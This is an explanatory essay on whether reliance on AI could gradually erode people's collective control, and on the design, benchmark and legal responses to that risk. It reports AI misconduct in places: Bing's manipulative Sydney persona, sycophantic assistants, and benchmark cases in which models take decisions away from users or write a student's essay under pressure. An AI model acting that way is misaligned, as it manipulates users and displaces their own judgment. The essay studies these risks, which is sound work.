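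Suppose a reporter at a small newspaper writes two stories a day about what she thinks the town should know. A reporter at a rival paper publishes six a day using an AI assistant, which suggests most of the topics. The rival paper attracts more readers and advertising, so the first paper has to adopt the same methods or close. The town's news changes, although neither the readers nor the reporters set out to change it.

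Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual dependence could add up to collective loss of control, but they don't show that this is happening. In the paragraphs Röttger and colleagues studied, AI made writers seem more extreme and still persuaded readers slightly more, which hints at the problem on a small scale. Greater clarity may explain part of the increase in persuasion. A team can also express someone's values better than she could alone.

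### Do people's choices line up?

The premise that many people hand similar decisions to AI has the most direct support. Sharma and colleagues reported in January that ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. People ask chatbots for personal guidance as well as facts, but nobody has measured what share of their decisions they leave to AI.

People might also go back to making their own decisions once the novelty fades. The chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected suggest the opposite, but the people who donated them were all still regular users, so the study couldn't include anyone who had lost interest and stopped.

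Even if many people defer to AI, their choices line up only if their tools lean the same way. Suppose a council asks residents about a planned cycle lane, and 1,000 people with no firm view send letters taking whichever side their AI assistant favours. They are divided equally among *k* assistants, each as likely to lean one way as the other. Let *r* be the correlation between any two assistants' leans, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The typical gap between the number of letters for and against (strictly, the root mean square) is then

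1,000 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

| How people choose a side | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| Each person tosses a coin | 32 letters |
| 100 assistants with unrelated leans | 100 letters |
| Four assistants with unrelated leans | 500 letters |
| 100 assistants with a correlation of 0.5 | 711 letters |
| Four assistants with a correlation of 0.5 | 791 letters |
| One assistant | 1,000 letters |

Competition helps a great deal if the assistants' leans are independent. But if those leans have a correlation of 0.5, going from four assistants to 100 makes little difference. The number of companies therefore matters less than whether their models lean the same way.

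There are some signs that models from different companies lean the same way. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT all changed readers' impressions in similar ways. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of the text on which companies trained later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. But neither example shows how often models lean the same way on questions that matter to society.

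Personalization should make people's choices less alike. A sycophantic assistant mostly repeats the user's own opinion, so the letters residents write to the council with its help would be about as divided as the residents already were. That weakens the argument that AI makes people choose alike. But personalization might not help people govern themselves, because those whose chatbots always agree with them could find it harder to compromise. Personalized tools can also all steer users toward whatever benefits every provider, such as spending more time with the tool.

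Two studies provide direct evidence of small shared effects. AI suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike, and X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed, a change that persisted after they switched it off. But neither study linked these effects to changes in an election, a law or a market, so the claim that they add up to something larger is an extrapolation.

### Could people stop?

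People may find it hard to give up a tool because others use it, like the students who felt trapped on TikTok. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have the same effect on culture as a whole. If most conversation and entertainment passed through AI, someone without it would be cut off, much as someone without a lawyer struggles to deal with the courts.

Users also depend on whoever controls the provider. This June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Customers could use other models in the meantime, so the episode is better evidence that people can lose a tool suddenly than that tools are hard to leave.

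The evidence on lost skills is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. A society also doesn't need everyone to keep a skill, as long as enough people do and they work where it's needed. This is easier to arrange for celestial navigation, which a navy can start teaching again, than for the everyday habit of forming one's own opinion.

Earlier alarms about lost abilities are a good reason for caution about predicting that dependence on AI will lead to collective loss of control. In Plato's Phaedrus, a king warns that writing will weaken memory, and many parents and teachers later feared that calculators would ruin children's mathematics. In 2003 the education researcher Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that calculators had not hindered students' mathematical skills. Students did better when calculators were part of both teaching and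 testing. Writing and calculators may have made people somewhat worse at remembering and at long division, but hardly anyone thinks they cost people control of society.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves a person to decide what to calculate and what to make of the answer, whereas AI can increasingly do all three. The printing press also spread ideas that people still had to write and choose. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but it doesn't show that people will give up those decisions. Other researchers disagree about whether any earlier technology is a useful guide. *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers are wrong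 to treat AI like earlier products, platforms or infrastructure.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Great wealth may therefore not protect a group that the economy no longer needs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their decline is a weak precedent for humanity as a whole losing it.

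### Would institutions stop answering to people?

AI could also increase people's collective influence by giving them help that only the well-connected used to get. Koh, a parent in Singapore in the study by Beacock and colleagues, used a chatbot to learn about support for an autistic son and could then judge whether clinicians were "worth their expertise". The participants with the least stable lives reported the largest gains in agency. If many people can now question a clinician or challenge a landlord, institutions may have to answer to more people.

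However, participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions and other complex systems than in the other areas of life studied. An actor in Germany described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The gains and the powerlessness are both feelings, and may not match what people could actually do. Some gains may also cancel out once everybody has them. A council might notice one tenant's well-argued letter, but if every tenant sends one, it may have AI summarize them all, leaving each tenant with no more influence than before.

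Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the protests, political movements and conflicts that could slow or reverse the trend. The lawsuits over addictive design are an example of such resistance, but they came long after companies started ranking feeds, and Meta's settlement mainly restricts teenagers' use.

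Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but answer that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. They think it is still possible to intervene, though they know of no plausible concrete plan for stopping the process. The dispute is largely about whether resistance would be stronger than the incentives to keep going, which neither paper measures.

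Another disagreement is over how quickly AI's effects will arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The three see institutions as a source of stability but think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

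If change comes slowly, people will have more time to respond. But gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on sudden change, and people can miss a slow shift more easily than a fast one. The extra time would help only if they used it to strengthen their institutions.

Even a serious loss of influence might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Officials might keep the legal right to overrule an AI system after losing the practical ability to do so. No study of individual users comes close to showing that this will happen.

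Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular content that humans create. These figures would measure how far AI had taken over, but testing the whole argument also requires results that could prove parts of it wrong.

| Claim | Support so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people hand similar decisions to AI | Direct, but the share of decisions is unknown | Long-term studies, including people who quit, find that users take decisions back |
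| Outputs reflect a few systems and providers | Direct for some traits, such as style | Different companies' models lean in unrelated ways on the same questions |
| Choices become correlated and affect society | Direct for small effects, extrapolation beyond them | Communities that use AI heavily stay as varied as similar ones that don't |
| People can't easily stop | Mixed | People who give up AI soon manage as well as they did before, at little cost |
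| People's joint ability to steer institutions declines | Extrapolation | Voters and workers can still change institutions where AI does most of the work |

### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

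Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th in the severity ratings by those who knew the subject. The experts were more worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands, which 23.5% put among their top three. On average, specialists in that risk gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy.

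Loss of human agency was a separate risk. One expert imagined people delegating more and more decisions to the same tools from two companies, which would weaken their critical thinking and give the companies' owners more influence. This scenario is close to the five-premise argument, but it is not a finding.

These ratings are opinions, and they may run high. Some participants nominated themselves, people who worry about AI may be keener to answer such a survey, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But five years is a short time for a gradual process, so an expert could rate overreliance as fairly mild until 2030 and still expect it to do serious harm later.

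## Design choices that keep decisions with the user

Designers can counter all four drivers of drift: defaults, unchecked trust, skill loss and optimization for engagement. They can do this because they choose which options are preselected, how easily people can get a finished answer and what a feed is optimized for. Most of the remedies make a tool slower or more demanding to use, so the burden on users matters as much as whether the remedies work.

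### Options without a default

The simplest way to avoid steering users with a default is not to set one. Joan's travel tool could show her the cheapest trip, the one with the latest departure and the one with the best hotel, and preselect none of them. Since each trip gives up something different, she has to work out what she cares about. This takes her a few minutes, and the tool still chooses which three trips she sees.

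*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a design called Evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, tested a lighter version. 300 people used chatbots built on GPT-3.5 to form opinions on subjects such as a carbon tax. One chatbot ended its answers by mentioning that some people supported the idea and others opposed it, without giving their reasons. Its users asked more questions, took longer and wrote longer opinions from more perspectives than users of a plain chatbot. A chatbot that summarized both sides straight away had no such effect, so having to ask seems to have mattered. The technique comes from television cliffhangers, and some companion apps use a similar one to stop people leaving, but it is easier to defend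 when users' curiosity leads them to the other side of an argument.

A tool can also hide its suggestions until the user asks for them. This spares people advice they didn't want, but it does little to help those who ask out of habit. In the experiments with film questions, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" even when they had to request the AI's advice.

A stricter design makes the user give her own answer before she sees the AI's, so that she thinks for herself first and has something to compare the AI's answer with. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite research by Zhi and colleagues in which people with enough time thought more critically when they started a task alone than when they had a language model's help from the beginning. But answering first takes effort every time, and that effort is wasted when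 the user has no opinion and doesn't need one.

### Making people stop and think

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision so that people think it through. Medicine and aviation have long used others, such as checklists. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported the first test of whether these steps reduce overreliance on AI.

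The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then swap it for one with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested swaps and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how well participants found the ingredient to remove.

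| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, and the three worked about equally well. But people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%). They were a little more likely to reject good advice as well as bad. Measured on the whole swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

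Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the only clear difference was that people found the forcing designs more complex. People also trusted those designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, though these differences could be due to chance.

The designs may also have helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, the share of ideal swaps when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence of unequal benefit is limited. The possibility is still a worry because people who dislike effortful thinking may need the most help.

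Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

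People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who got the what-if questions accepted the most. Neither group differed clearly from people who got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who looked for assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those with no questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that forcing questions help. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked, since they found the what-if questions more helpful.

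Chen and Gero gave 24 people six versions of a chatbot for short writing tasks. One asked for the user's draft answer first, another replied only with questions, and a third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys. All six made the work slower and more demanding, but also made people feel that the text was more their own. Even holding down keys had this effect, so the feeling may partly reflect effort and doesn't prove that people did more of the thinking. Chen and Gero conclude that friction is useful when the extra effort goes into the task, but obstructive when it goes into managing the interface.

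A designer can also make answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This fits the rule that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, because a good explanation lowers *c*. A chatbot answering a tenant's question could quote the lease clause it relied on, and she could compare the clause with the answer in seconds. If the answer depends on a law she has never heard of, quoting the lease won't help much.

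### Hints, study modes and practice

To prevent skill loss, a tool has to let the user do the part of the task she needs to practise. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment did this and avoided the harm that the plain chatbot caused. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have similar study modes that ask guiding questions.

*Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided AI, unrestricted AI and no AI in an undergraduate statistics course. Students with guided AI did best on all three quizzes they took without help. On the quiz with the largest gap, they scored 23 points more than students without AI (interval 5 to 39) and 16 more than students with unrestricted AI (−0.4 to 33). They also scored about 14 points more than both other groups on the final exam, but this difference could have been due to chance.

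Students can leave a study mode or ask another chatbot the same question. Withholding answers can also discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more, according to research cited in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026). Maier and colleagues therefore tried leaving all the help available and telling people how they were using it.

In one experiment, 704 adults in Britain practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Between questions, some saw a report on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. Some could earn 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, but only 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

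| Group | Practice questions with a complete answer requested | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with reports | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Reports roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer and raised their odds of getting a test question right by about half. Both results are only just distinguishable from chance. The points discouraged people from using the assistant at all, but had no detectable effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores.

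The reports seem to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with reports and 70% of the time without them. The assistant did no clear harm even without reports, perhaps because people had to request a complete answer deliberately. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did.

People who already have a skill can keep it by working without the tool now and then. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. A hospital could similarly switch off its colonoscopy software on some days, but if the software helps doctors find growths, they would miss more of them on those days. Doctors could instead mark growths in recorded videos before seeing what the software found. Nobody has yet shown how much practice of either kind is enough.

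### Feeds and limits that users control

A company can give users' stated preferences more weight in its ranking formula, and it can also let users decide how to rank posts. Bluesky, a social network, lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have built, including one for posts by people who rarely post. A user can pick a ranking method she understands, though most people probably won't change the default.

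Controls also have to work. In a 2022 Mozilla study with more than 22,000 volunteers, pressing "Not interested" on YouTube prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. A user who presses such a button and sees no change may reasonably stop trying to control her feed.

People can also set limits on their own use, which worked in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But if Joan can raise her limit with one tap, she will do so at midnight. If a higher limit takes effect only the next day, the decision she made at noon still holds at midnight. The drawback is that she will sometimes have a good reason to go over, such as a long message from her sister, and the limit will block that along with another hour of clips.

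Usage reports, such as the analysis chatbot users saw of their own histories, are easier to ignore than limits but don't restrict what users can do. The reports on fractions arrived between questions, when people could act on them immediately. A monthly summary might have much less effect.

### What developers say they aim for

AI companies have published standards on reliance close to the test of endorsement on reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Claude may voice concerns but should respect a user's right to decide matters within her own life. It should also consider her long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic". Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should treat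 a user differently if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to raise concerns and then respect the user's decision. It also tells them not to flatter users, and to support their relationships with other people instead of encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on AI.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models behave in this way. It gave them 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and another model graded the replies.

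| What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respects an unusual value instead of steering the user to a conventional one | 42% |
| Corrects a false claim in the user's message | 40% |
| Leaves an important life decision to the user | 39% |
| Helps a student learn without giving the answer | 34% |
| Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33% |
| Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |

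Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. They averaged 60% for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26% for OpenAI's and 18% for xAI's. Models typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining close relationships with users, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

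In October, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in simulated conversations, using criteria combined from HumanAgencyBench and 25 other sources. On learning and skill development, the models showed the desired behaviour in 46% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesired behaviour in only 16%. On agency and purpose, the figures were 56% and 44%.

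Some models started well but gave way under pressure. A simulated user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for help weighing a job offer in another city. The model began with questions and a way to compare the jobs, but when the user got frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a simulated student for her ideas, but ended up writing her whole essay.

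These scores don't show how much agency real people lose. The users were simulated, and reviewers rated the pressure they applied as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample of conversations. What counts as a good reply is also a matter of opinion. A user who has thought about a job offer for weeks may want a straight answer, and a friend who gave her one wouldn't be taking over her life. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer lower-scoring models, and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

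### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding on public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus moves the date to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

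Judging by Skitka's students and the Polish clerks, awareness and the power to overrule a system may not be enough. Article 26 may help more, because it requires organizations that use these systems to give the people overseeing them training, authority and support. Neither article covers an ordinary chatbot that someone asks about her sister.

The Digital Services Act already applies, and its Article 25 bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article covers platforms that publish users' content, so a chatbot on its own may fall outside it. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, but doesn't require them to make it the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep users'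 choice of such a feed, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back to the profiled one.

The planned Digital Fairness Act would address dark patterns and addictive design across consumer services. The European Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so no company has to follow it yet.

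### When users prefer the easier version

A company that adds friction may lose customers to one that doesn't. Writers preferred an AI paragraph less often when the model had selected it for fidelity to their views, and participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment favoured the less effective questions. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes the same conflict in tools for political discussion, where users may prefer agreement and simplicity to being challenged.

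Suppose two chatbots have 50 million users each. If only one starts asking people for their own answer before giving its own, 5 million of its users switch to the other. If both do it, each loses 1 million users, who stop using chatbots.

| | Users of chatbot A | Users of chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adds friction | 50 million | 50 million |
| Only A adds friction | 45 million | 55 million |
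| Both add friction | 49 million | 49 million |

Each company keeps more users by leaving friction out, whatever its rival does. Even a company that wants to protect its users would lose 5 million of them if it added friction alone. A rule requiring both companies to add friction would reduce that loss to 1 million.

However, users' preferences aren't fixed. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2026) analysed 49 essays by students at three Swiss schools on whether AI changes what it means to learn. About half asked for AI that supports thinking, for example by asking questions or giving feedback without the solution. Students writing for school may have guessed what their teachers hoped to read, and they might want the answer when they're working late at night. Companies mostly measure what people want while they're using the product, but they could also ask them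 when they aren't in the middle of a task.

One response is to add friction only where the stakes are high. In the experiment with meals, forcing designs stopped people from following about 16 in every 100 wrong suggestions. If they worked as well on a travel tool that is wrong 2% of the time, a 30-second wait would be worth it only when a mistake costs more than

0.5 / (0.02 × 0.16) ≈ 156 minutes

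A missed connection rarely costs that much, but a non-refundable flight booked for the wrong date easily could. The calculation leaves out good suggestions that people reject because of the wait, so the real threshold is probably higher.

This approach misses decisions that are small on their own but add up. None of the four permissions that led to Joan's 6 a.m. flight would have seemed important enough to justify a wait. If the permissions expired after each trip, she would have to consider them together before the next trip, which would take a minute or two.

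Users could also set their own rules, which respects their differences. But in Yan's simulated day of errands, people who had set rules still approved most of the agent's extra actions. People who dislike effortful thinking may also be the least likely to set rules. Rules probably work better when they settle a matter in advance, as a spending cap does, than when they only require the agent to ask again later.

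Shared legal standards address the competition problem directly, and the clause about rivals in Meta's settlement has the same aim. But a legal standard can lock in a bad design for years. European privacy rules led websites to ask for consent to tracking, and many people now click through the consent banners without reading them. If a law required a warning on every chatbot answer, people would probably stop reading those too.

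### The charge of paternalism

Critics can fairly ask why a designer should decide how much thinking other people do. If an adult asks for a finished letter and gets questions about her feelings instead, the tool has decided for her how she spends her time, which is the problem the questions were supposed to prevent. The objection is strongest when a chatbot refuses to give an opinion to someone who has asked for one and understands its limits.

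This objection is weaker against the other remedies, because leaving a box unticked, quoting a source or making an off switch work takes no option away from anyone. The version without friction isn't neutral either, since autoplay is also a designer's choice. Designers often have to set some default, and they can choose the one that users would be more likely to endorse on reflection.

A reasonable compromise is a protective default that an adult can turn off permanently. The student could start in study mode, and if she turned it off, it would stay off. Since people tend to keep defaults, even this would influence many who never thought about it, so a company should have evidence that the default helps them. Such evidence is still limited for most forcing designs, but it is stronger for the time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested.
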